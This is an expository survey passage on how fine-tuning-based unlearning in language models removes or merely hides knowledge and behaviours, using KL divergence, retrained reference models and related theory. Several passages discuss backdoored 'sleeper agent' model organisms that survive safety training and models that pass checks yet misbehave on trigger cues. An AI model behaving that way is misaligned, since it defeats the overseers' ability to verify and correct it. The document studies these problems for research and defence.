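# Distribution-matching explanations of what fine-tuning-based unlearning removes and what it leaves

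## Unlearning by fine-tuning and what it means to match a distribution

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. The cleanest way is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data, but for a large language model that is far too expensive to do on request. Most methods therefore train the existing model a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops showing the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. The first motive was privacy law, chiefly the European Union's "right to be forgotten". Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, also lists removing copyrighted text, outdated facts, toxic content and dangerous capabilities as motives.

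It is surprisingly hard to predict whether the fine-tuning will work. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to train a deliberately planted bad behaviour out of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless replies mostly removed the behaviour from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on another version of the same model. Training the second version to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the behaviour, did remove it. On one 8-billion-parameter model, neither treatment worked, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

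Distribution-matching explanations try to explain results like these by the output distribution that training pushes the model towards. They hold that the choice of target distribution, the measure of distance from it and the prompts used in training determine what disappears. The term covers an idea found in several separate lines of work, not a single theory.

### The model as a distribution

A language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible continuation y of a prompt x. It computes a probability for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation. The probabilities of all continuations make up the model's output distribution.

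A model's distribution includes the probabilities of answers it doesn't output. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *SoK*, that a model which always picks the most likely token may never produce a supposedly forgotten answer and still give it a high probability. The distribution also covers every possible prompt, while training uses only some of them. Coverage means the range of prompts and partial responses to which the training objective applies.

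Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the standard definition of the task. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone, called the retrained reference model here and the "oracle" in many papers. (Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the original model before unlearning.) Ren and colleagues express the same goal as finding the output distribution p that minimises D(p, p′), where p′ is the output distribution of the retrained reference model and D is a measure of distance between distributions, which they leave unspecified.

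For language models that ideal is mostly out of reach. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that full retraining is generally infeasible and that outside auditors often cannot access the data. Liu raises the more awkward problem that nobody knows what the retrained model would do. A model that had never seen that Joe Biden is a politician might guess at random who he is or be confidently wrong, and a distance measure would score those two outcomes very differently.

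### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part, but it is not symmetric, so there are two versions. Write q for the target distribution and p for the model, and sum over all continuations y of a given prompt:

Forward KL: KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

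Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes a model most for leaving out something the target includes. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model most for producing what the target almost never would. Suppose the target refuses a certain question 99 times in 100, while the model still answers it half the time. Forward KL is then about 0.64 and reverse KL about 1.61 (in natural logarithms), so reverse KL penalizes the same leftover behaviour about two and a half times as heavily.

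Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the cross-entropy: the average of −log p(y) over the responses in the data. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the short argument that this amounts to forward KL. With q now standing for the distribution that produced the responses,

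−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

= H(q) + KL(q, p)

H(q), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL to the data distribution by the same amount. When the data consist only of good responses, the loss has no term that directly penalises the old behaviour. On the training prompts, the old behaviour becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one and the new responses take up more of the total. On other prompts, the loss does not determine whether the old behaviour becomes less likely.

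Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently: the model produces responses, a reward function r scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is on-policy training when the responses come from the model under training. The KL-regularised form also charges the model for drifting from a reference policy p0, usually the model as it stood when training began. It maximises the average reward minus β × KL(p, p0), where β sets the price of drift. The best possible distribution has a closed form,

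q(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the target is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising the RL objective is the same as minimising reverse KL to this q. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, state the exact identity: the gap between the current value of the objective and the best achievable value equals β × KL(p, q).

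Under this formula, no finite penalty reduces the probability of a bad response to zero, because the target is a reweighted copy of the model that produces it. If β = 1 and a bad response scores 5 points below a good one that was equally likely at the start, the target makes the good response e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the bad one. Real training may not suppress the bad response even this much. Fan cautions that the popular algorithms optimise stand-ins for this objective and need not reach its optimum.

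Korbak and colleagues, writing about alignment in general, separate the problem of choosing a target distribution from that of approximating it. This distinction carries over well to unlearning, where a behaviour can survive either because the target still contains it or because training never reached the target.

### The losses people use

Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest method. It raises the loss on the forget set, where ordinary training would lower it, in the hope of reversing the original learning. This means minimising the average of log p(y|x) over the forget set, an objective with no lower bound because log p has none. Zhang and colleagues analyse a toy classifier in which the updates stay about the same size even after an example has effectively been forgotten, so the model keeps changing. In their language-model experiments, the output soon became gibberish. In distribution-matching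 terms, the problem is that the objective lowers the probability of certain text without specifying where that probability should go.

The common fix is to add a retain loss. Ren and colleagues describe two kinds: ordinary training on the retain set, and a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on retain prompts close to those of the original model. Both provide a target for the retain prompts but still leave the forget prompts without one.

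Preference-style losses slow the ascent down. Direct preference optimisation, a standard alignment method, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half and called the result negative preference optimisation (NPO). It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log (1 + [p(y|x) / p0(y|x)]^β)

where p0 is the original model. The added 1 does the work. Once the forgotten text has become much less likely than it was under p0, the loss flattens out near zero and the push fades. As β shrinks towards zero the update turns back into plain gradient ascent.

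Training on substitute answers gives the model an explicit target for the forget prompts. The designer writes new responses, such as "I don't know" or a plausible but false detail, and runs SFT on them, which by the algebra above minimizes forward KL to a distribution the designer chose. Some methods instead specify the whole distribution directly, for instance equal probability for every token. Qiu and colleagues consider this an advantage because a written label specifies only one token at each position.

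Another method is plain fine-tuning on good data, with no forget set in the loss. Liu lists it among the entries to a 2023 unlearning competition, where entrants trained on the retain set in the "hope that catastrophic forgetting takes care of unlearning". (Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.) The helpful-and-harmless training in the Llama experiments takes the same approach to safety. But *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* shows that, for linear regression, such training can reach zero loss on the retained data and forget nothing.

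### Facts, capabilities and tendencies

"Unlearning" can mean removing a fact or a capability. A fact is a single piece of information, such as the birthplace of one of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a widely used benchmark. A capability is a skill that applies across many prompts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from one small model and Korean from another. Nobody can list every example of a skill, so their forget and retain sets are curated samples of unwanted and wanted behaviour. These samples need not come from the original training data.

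A behavioural tendency is what a model does by default among the things it is able to do. A model that cheats on exam questions can often answer them honestly too, and it will still be able to cheat after successful unlearning, so ignorance is the wrong target. Qiu and colleagues group biases and capabilities with people and books as "entities" to unlearn. This grouping is useful for building a forget set, but it makes it less clear what a clean model would look like.

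He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, distinguish tendencies from knowledge, and one of their baselines shows why the distinction matters. They trained models to follow hints that point to a wrong answer. Before this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, already switched to the hinted answer on about 26% of the questions it otherwise got right, so the natural level of this behaviour was not zero.

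### Hidden or gone

Suppression means only that a behaviour no longer appears, and it may still be easy to bring back. Robust removal means that the behaviour is gone and is no easier to relearn than it would be for a model that never had it to learn. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intended, but acknowledge that gradient ascent, the leading method intended for removal, seems in practice to suppress.

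A relearning test is the standard way to tell the difference. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model, typically on the forget set, and measures how fast the lost behaviour returns. Lee and colleagues run the test at several learning rates and count the worst result. The test needs a retrained reference model for comparison, because any capable network can be taught multiplication. Only relearning faster than the reference model is evidence that something was left behind. Prompt-based attacks need the same control. Ren and colleagues cite work in which attackers optimised the model's input embeddings directly and "recovered" knowledge that the model had never seen.

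He and colleagues test the treated model by retraining it on the data that caused the bad behaviour. As a milder test, they also fine-tune the treated model on unrelated reasoning problems, as a later developer might, and check whether the behaviour returns.

Much of the evidence about tendencies comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known bad behaviour so they can study its removal. Many of these have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. The hint-following model of He and colleagues is one example. Their other organism has no identifiable trigger. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gives harmful replies to many kinds of everyday questions. The best-known organisms are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, whose backdoors survived SFT, RL from human feedback and adversarial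 training, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts. The Llama results above come from attempts to repeat that work.

Model organisms are convenient to study because the experimenter knows what to look for. Developers who find a bad behaviour in the wild may not know what triggers it or how far it extends.

### Four views and three disputes

Three views are based on the output distribution. The first takes the retrained reference model as the target, so unlearning should remove only what that model would lack. The second holds that the choice of target and the direction of the divergence determine what is removed. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan argue this for accidental forgetting, and applying it to deliberate removal is an inference from their theory. The third holds that the distributions match only within the coverage of the training, and that the old behaviour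 may persist outside it. The opposing view is based on the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Two models can give the same outputs and still differ in what they would quickly relearn, as Lee and colleagues found when they trained a model to match an oracle almost perfectly.

The views disagree on whether fine-tuning can remove knowledge or only hide it, whether the training method determines if a hidden behaviour is removed, and whether removal extends beyond the prompts used in training. On the second question, *Suppression hierarchy* reports average suppression of 83% for SFT and 13% for on-policy RL, but He and colleagues found that RL held up better than SFT under retraining in their model organism without a trigger. On the third, *Conditional misalignment* describes models that pass standard checks after fine-tuning on good data but misbehave when a prompt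 contains cues from the bad data.

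## First view: unlearning should remove only what a retrained model would lack

On this view, unlearning should aim to match the retrained reference model because the influence of some training examples is the difference between a model trained with them and one trained without them. Removing less than this difference leaves part of the data's effect in place, while removing more destroys knowledge that came from other data, which nobody asked to delete. The retrained reference model shows the right amount to remove for each prompt.

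### The (ε, δ) definition

Training involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the examples vary between runs, so the same data yields a slightly different model each time. For this reason the standard definition of unlearning, from Neel and colleagues in 2021, compares two distributions over models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out as follows. Let T(D) be the model that the training procedure T produces from the dataset D, let S be the forget set, and let U be the unlearning procedure. D \ S is then the retain set. U meets the definition if, for every dataset D, forget set S and collection R of possible models,

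Pr[T(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(T(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(T(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

The form comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have exactly the same distribution. Excessive forgetting violates the first inequality, and leftover knowledge violates the second because the unlearned model then does something a retrained model almost never would. R is a collection of weights, but the guarantee also covers a model's answers because they depend only on its weights.

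Suppose a model answers questions about facts A and B correctly with probability 0.95 each. Fact A appears in both the forget set and the retain set, so retraining lowers its probability only to 0.90. Fact B appears only in the forget set, and its probability falls to 0.01. With ε at zero, the original model already meets the condition for answers about A if δ is 0.05, but for B it would need a δ of 0.94. A model that refuses both questions differs from the retrained model in its probability of answering correctly by 0.01 for B and 0.90 for A.

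A behaviour should therefore disappear only to the extent that it depended on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues make this prediction. If a retrained model would still get a "forgotten" example right because it generalises from similar data, the unlearned model should get it right too.

### Memorisation and cross-influence

The drop in the example corresponds to a quantity that researchers already used to study memorisation. Feldman defined the counterfactual memorisation score of a training example i, with input x_i and label y_i, in 2020:

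mem(T, D, i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D without i]

If each fact appears in a single training example in the forget set, fact A has a score of 0.05 and fact B has a score of 0.94. Examples with high scores tend to be unusual. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a photo of a cat labeled "chair". A model can learn that label only by training on that photo.

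Cross-influence, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, measures the effect of example i on the answer to a different example j:

xinf(T, D, i, j) = Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D without i]

Together, the memorisation and cross-influence scores predict what correct removal should do. If both are low for the forget set, the right action is to leave the model unchanged. If memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the model should fail only on the forgotten examples. If both are high, correct removal will also damage answers to other questions, and that damage is not a flaw in the method.

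Memorisation scores for single examples can be misleading, though. If two examples in the forget set state fact B, deleting only one changes little, because the model can still learn the fact from the other. Each example therefore has a score near zero, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were deleted.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of deletion in linear regression, for forget sets of any size. When a single example is deleted, retraining multiplies the model's error on it by 1 + k/n, where n is the number of training examples and k is the example's leverage. Leverage is high when few retained examples resemble the deleted one. In this sense, fact A has low leverage and fact B has high leverage.

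### The missing targets

Most unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set, but the developer doesn't know how far to raise it. Each forgotten example has its own correct loss, which is the loss a retrained model would have on it, and the developer doesn't have that value. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing targets problem and credits Hayes and colleagues with identifying it.

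In the invented example, the loss (−log of the probability) starts at about 0.05 for both facts and should rise to 0.11 for fact A and 4.61 for fact B. Suppose the developer stops when both losses have reached 2.3, a probability of 0.10. The loss is then too high for A, which a retrained model would still know, and too low for B, which remains ten times as likely as it should be.

Georgiev and colleagues observed the same thing in SCRUB, a widely used method that pushes a model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled photos, different forgotten images reached the right output at different times and many then went past it, so no single stopping time suited them all.

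Matching the average loss doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and used several methods to make it forget one digit, tuning each until its forget loss matched that of a retrained model. The resulting models still differed widely in accuracy on the forgotten digit and in KL divergence from the retrained model.

Their formulas also show how far a common method, gradient difference, overshoots. It combines a retain loss with gradient ascent weighted by ρ. For a single forgotten example in linear regression, if training runs to the end, its error is 1/(1 − ρk/n) times the retrained model's, so any positive ρ overshoots. If k/n is 0.5 and ρ is 1, retraining multiplies the original error by 1.5 and gradient difference multiplies it by 3.

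### Matching the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues imagined that the targets were available because the developer could see a retrained reference model's outputs, though not its weights. Their method, oracle matching, fine-tunes the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and a random sample of the retain set. The loss is the squared difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. No loss has to increase without limit, and once the model's output on an example reaches its target, it generally stays there.

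Georgiev and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. The CIFAR-10 experiments used nine forget sets. Three were random, with 10, 100 and 1,000 images, and six were coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way. For each image, they recorded the margin (how strongly a model favours the correct class) in 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of margins. They call this measure KLoM, and a value of zero means a perfect match.

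Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on forgotten, retained and unseen images, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. A retain-set sample of about 4% of the data was enough for the match to extend to most other retained images.

Of course, anyone who has the retrained model's outputs has already paid for retraining. Datamodel Matching replaces those outputs with predictions, in four steps:

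1. Train many models, each on a random half of the training set, and record their outputs on an image x. Georgiev and colleagues used between 1,000 and 20,000 models.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output on x from which examples were in the training half. The coefficient β_i(x) estimates how much training example i adds to that output.
3. Predict the retrained model's output by subtraction: h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), where f(x) is the original model's output and the sum runs over the forget set.
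4. Fine-tune the original model towards h(x) on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

The result was nearly as good as matching the true outputs. Several of the older methods did worse than leaving the model alone.

In one ablation, Georgiev and colleagues kept only each example's effect on itself (its memorisation score) and dropped all the effects between examples (cross-influence). This made no difference for random forget sets, but the predictions became clearly worse for coherent groups, because similar images reinforce one another. Real deletion requests usually concern related data, so cross-influence can't be ignored.

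The low compute figure excludes steps 1 and 2, because a developer runs them only once and can reuse the result for many requests. A faster estimator called TRAK cut the compute for these steps a thousandfold and gave weaker but still useful results. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that even the least compute-intensive attribution methods take about as much compute as training the original model, and that they have tested only classifiers with few classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so extending the method directly would take a great deal of compute. The match was also imperfect on some retained images, possibly because the fine-tuning reversed some of the original overfitting.

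A small linear experiment in the same paper helps explain why the forget set has to be included in training. The experiment used 400 input dimensions and 100 training examples, with 5 to forget. Less than 0.01% of the change the weights needed was in directions covered by the retained examples, so matching outputs on those examples alone made almost no progress. Ordinary training on the retain set moved the weights in the other directions only through regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which was slow when the penalty was weak. The weights moved quickly once the five forgotten examples were included with their correct targets.

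All of this concerns outputs, which, as Lee and colleagues found, can match while the lost skill remains quick to relearn.

### Why gradient ascent can provably fail

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that careful tuning cannot always solve the missing targets problem. In some cases, they argue, there is no right place to stop, because the forget set and the retain set are statistically related.

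Random forget sets are the easiest case. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten examples, so to that model they are just like test examples, and it should do about as well on both. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues bound the chance that the two accuracies differ by t or more:

Pr(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|t²)

where |F| is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 random examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. If the retrained model is 94% accurate on test data, it will be close to 94% accurate on the forget set too. A method that drives forget-set accuracy far below that is moving away from its target.

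Their second argument covers forget sets that aren't random and uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They compare the weights that minimise each of three objectives: the loss on all the data, the loss on the retain set, and the retain loss minus the forget loss. In their simplest setting, each example involves a single feature, and the weight on that feature depends on how common it is. In an invented case, half of 900 retained examples have the feature but only a quarter of 100 forgotten ones do, so it occurs in 47.5% of the full data and 50% of the retained data. Retraining should therefore raise its weight slightly, from 1.30 to 1.33 with a regularisation strength of 0.1. Subtracting the forget loss instead lowers the weight to 0.96, because the feature then counts as if it occurred in 50% − 25% = 25% of examples.

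The original model lies between the retrained model and the solution that descent and ascent move toward, so even the first step moves away from the retrained model. Stopping early therefore can't help, and leaving the original model unchanged would have been better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens over a range of forget-set proportions and show numerically that it can also happen when the forget and retain sets involve different but correlated features.

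Training a non-linear model on the retain set afterwards sometimes fails to repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a toy problem with 14 points at four positions, in which the task is to forget two of the four positive points at the last position. Retraining keeps the original decision boundary and classifies 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. In the ascent objective, the two forgotten points cancel the two that should stay, so the boundary moves to fit a lone negative point elsewhere, and the model classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. Further fine-tuning doesn't restore the original boundary because the model is stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small training steps can't improve on.

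The experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the theory. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without retain-set training, either barely changed the model or broke it. When the images to be forgotten were the most influential ones, no run showed any sign of unlearning. Some runs seemed to work when only ten random images had to be forgotten, but identifying those runs required comparing them with retrained models, which a developer wouldn't have.

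These proofs cover particular kinds of data, and ascent does work on others. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of the right size succeeds for linear classifiers and for a class of small neural networks. In the linear case, the resulting classifier points in nearly the same direction as the retrained one. The guarantee still depends on choosing the step size correctly.

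### How far existing methods end up from the target

For language models, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, measured the distance directly. Their measure, FADE, adds up both directions of KL divergence between the retrained model r and the unlearned model u:

FADE = KL(r, u) + KL(u, r)

They estimate it by sampling 100 answers to each question and measuring the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. Including both directions matters because KL(r, u) alone can be small while the model still leaks forgotten text, as Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temper-Then-Tilt*.

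Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of it with five methods. As a baseline, they measured FADE between retrained models that differed only in their random seeds. No method got near that baseline. Negative preference optimisation levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent moved further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. The results were similar for image generators. Before unlearning, a model that could generate images in the style of Monet had a FADE of 84.4. Four unlearning methods raised this to between 172 and 335, while two retrained models were only 0.27 apart.

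When asked for the profession of an invented author's father, retrained models made natural guesses, such as a videographer or a dermatologist in Taipei. The unlearned models gave each of these guesses a probability below 1 in 20,000. The model treated with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives", and another often replied that it didn't cover the subject. TOFU's own score, which compares the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, can miss such failures completely. After gradient ascent on 1% of the data, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where zero is best, although the model could still repeat word for word answers it was meant to forget.

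These results partly answer Liu's worry that nobody knows what a retrained model would do. On TOFU, retrained models with different seeds make broadly similar guesses, so the target is fairly stable. But these models all start from the same pretrained Llama and repeat only the last stage of training, so guesses from models retrained from scratch would probably vary more.

Training in stages also makes it harder to match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the outcome of methods that use only gradients from the forget set depends on the order of the model's earlier training stages. Models that had gone through the same stages in different orders lost different amounts of mathematical ability during unlearning, with a spread of over 20% on a school-maths benchmark. A method that doesn't take the order into account can't match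 the retrained model in every case. This result doesn't apply to oracle matching, which uses retained examples and explicit targets, but most language-model developers don't have such targets.

### Untraining and unlearning

If a method meets this standard perfectly and leaves fact A at exactly 0.90, a safety tester who wanted the fact gone would still record a failure. Triantafillou and colleagues think much of the confusion in the field comes from cases like this, and they propose separate names for the two goals. Untraining removes the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set S, so its reference is T(D \ S), as in the (ε, δ) definition. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Its reference is T(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the behaviour, including those outside the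 forget set.

They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data contains many more circles but few stars. After correct untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining data, but it no longer recognises the star. After correct unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

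Confusing these two goals causes errors in both directions. Goel and colleagues tested removal methods on corrupted training data and found that methods that worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when it held only some of them. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that these methods were built for untraining, so nobody should have expected them to generalise to corrupted examples outside the forget set. Li and colleagues found that after negative preference optimisation a model stopped producing the exact answers it had been trained to forget but still produced paraphrases of them. That is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge, but it may not be if the goal was to remove one text.

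The opposite mistake is to treat successful untraining as proof of unlearning. A standard test of untraining is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. A model can pass this test on every example in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the dangerous subject they came from. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore class the removal of dangerous capabilities and backdoors as unlearning, and deletion requests from individuals as untraining.

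### Deleting samples can leave the domain

In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) tested how much of a domain a developer must delete before a retrained model loses it. They deleted data and then trained again from scratch, so every model in their experiments is a case of untraining with no approximation error.

One experiment used a classifier trained to detect toxic comments. The domain to forget was comments with common swear words, which made up 8.6% of the training data. The classifier still caught about 88% of such comments until about 80% of those in the training data were deleted. Even then, the best rule for choosing which comments to delete lowered that share by only about 20 percentage points. In another experiment, the domain was the cat photos in CIFAR-10. Halving the accuracy on cats required deleting 80% of the cat photos when they were chosen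 at random, and 50% when they were chosen well. The examples left after many deletions are enough to teach a model most of the domain.

Allouah and colleagues define success in terms of distributions. Let p1 be the distribution to forget, p2 the one to keep, and p the distribution of the edited data. They require

KL(p1, p) ≥ α and KL(p2, p) ≤ ε

so that the edited data is far from the unwanted domain and close to the rest. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the (ε, δ) definition.) Their selection rule deletes the unwanted examples that differ most from the data to keep. Across their experiments it needed 15% to 72% fewer deletions than random choice, with the largest savings when the two distributions were similar.

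Their analysis also shows what it costs to forget too much. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the smallest possible ε for a given α is

ε = (√α − √KL(p1, p2))²

whenever α is at least KL(p1, p2). Data from p2 alone, with the unwanted domain entirely absent, gives α = KL(p1, p2) and ε = 0. This is the natural counterpart of the retrained reference model. Going beyond it damages what should stay: if KL(p1, p2) is 2, pushing α up to 4 costs an ε of at least 0.34. The first view makes the same point about individual facts, since a model that knows less than the reference has lost something it should have kept.

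### Behaviours without a complete forget set

For a tendency such as flattery, S_full probably doesn't exist. Flattering text occurs throughout a pretraining corpus in varying degrees, and reasonable people would disagree about which text to count. Each choice gives a different retrained model. A forget set of sample conversations doesn't determine which of these models unlearning should match, because the same samples could be examples of flattery, of agreeing with users, or of politeness in general.

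Triantafillou and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their definition as conceptual, and say that in practice a developer may be unable to list every instance of a behaviour, and that a forget set containing only part of S_full doesn't uniquely specify the behaviour. They respond by limiting the definition to cases where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful reference, which excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images. They also note that developers working with large pretrained models often don't control the training data, and that the examples in a forget set may never have been part of it.

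The limit is reasonable, but it excludes many of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to remove. Model organisms are an exception, because the experimenter planted the behaviour and has all the examples that caused it. The reference is therefore the same model without that training. Triantafillou and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the theory implies that successful unlearning would return the model to its earlier rate of the behaviour. For the hint-following model of He and colleagues, that rate was well above zero.

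Outside such experiments, a developer has some freedom in choosing the reference. Georgiev and colleagues compare with the retrained model by default when they use KLoM, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" because any useful distribution of models that doesn't depend on the forget set would do. A model that outputs guesses and a model that outputs refusals could both qualify, even though their responses to the same question would be very different.

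## Second view: the target and the divergence decide what goes

A developer who wants a model to forget where an invented author was born could train it to respond with a plausible guess, a refusal or an empty reply. On the second view, the choice of target and divergence determines what unlearning removes and what replaces it.

### The retain distribution as a reweighted model

Block and colleagues assume that the original model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly. The data consist of a retain set and a forget set, so the model's distribution p0 is a mixture:

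p0(y) = (1 − γ) p_r(y) + γ p_f(y)

Here p_r is the distribution of the retained data, p_f is the distribution of the forgotten data, and γ is the forget set's share of the total. The target is p_r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output y came from the retain set is

P(retain | y) = (1 − γ) p_r(y) / p0(y)

and rearranging this gives

p_r(y) = p0(y) × P(retain | y) / (1 − γ)

The target is the original model with each output reweighted by the probability that it belongs to the retain set. Suppose γ is 0.1 and an answer has probability 0.90 in the forgotten data and 0.02 in the retained data. The original model gives it probability 0.108, and one in six of its occurrences comes from the retain set. Reweighting gives 0.108 × (1/6) / 0.9 = 0.02, which matches its probability in the retained data. The answer remains possible because it has some support in those data.

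The target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning is p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. If the reward r(y) is β log P(retain | y), this equals p0(y) P(retain | y) / Z, the original distribution conditioned on retain. For an output that occurs only in the forget set, P(retain | y) is zero and the reward is minus infinity, so no finite penalty can reach this target.

In practice nobody knows P(retain | y), so Block and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate it and multiply the model's probabilities by the classifier's output. They freeze the model, so their method is not fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can remove the classifier and recover the original model. The method is useful here as a theory of the target and of how errors in approximating the target cause leaks.

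### A small divergence can hide a leak

Suppose the target gives two acceptable answers a probability of 0.4999995 each and an unwanted answer a probability of 0.000001. After training, the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Forward KL is about 0.010 and reverse KL is about 0.082. The match looks nearly perfect by forward KL, but the model still gives the unwanted answer 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the target does.

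Forward KL is small because the target almost never produces the unwanted answer. Here it measures the 1% of probability missing from the good answers, and it would be about the same if the target produced the unwanted answer only once in a billion times. Reverse KL includes the term 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001), which grows without limit as the target's probability for the unwanted answer approaches zero.

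The usual retain loss has the same limitation. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes forward KL to the original model as the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning.

Block and colleagues therefore use two measures of error for an estimate p̂ of the target p_r. Retain Error is the forward KL divergence, KL(p_r, p̂). Forget Error is the average of |p_r(y) − p̂(y)| over outputs drawn from the forgotten data, so it measures the mismatch where a leak would occur.

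### Why concentrated data leak

The bounds on these errors depend on the classifier's excess risk δ, which is the gap between its cross-entropy loss and the lowest loss any classifier could achieve:

Retain Error ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Forget Error ≤ M √(2δ / (1 − γ))

M is the peak height of p_f. It is large when the forgotten data are concentrated on a few outputs. (The theory covers continuous outputs, so M is a density and can be greater than 1.)

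With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.1, Retain Error is at most 0.011. If the forgotten data follow a Gaussian with variance 1, M is about 0.40 and Forget Error is at most 0.06. If the variance is one millionth, M is about 399 and the bound rises to 59, which is too loose to be useful. A tighter analysis would not remove this dependence on M, because Block and colleagues prove that, when p_f is uniform and doesn't overlap with p_r, some classifier with excess risk at most δ produces a Forget Error of order M × δ.

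Memorised text is concentrated in this way. Suppose a model gives a memorised answer probability 0.999 and the only alternative 0.001, and a fairly good classifier scores them 0.01 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.00999 and 0.001, so after normalisation the model still gives the memorised answer 91% of the time. The classifier has cut the odds of the memorised answer a hundredfold, but only from about 1,000 to 1 down to about 10 to 1.

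The remedy is tempering, which flattens the original distribution before the classifier reweights it:

p̂(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1/T) × f(y)

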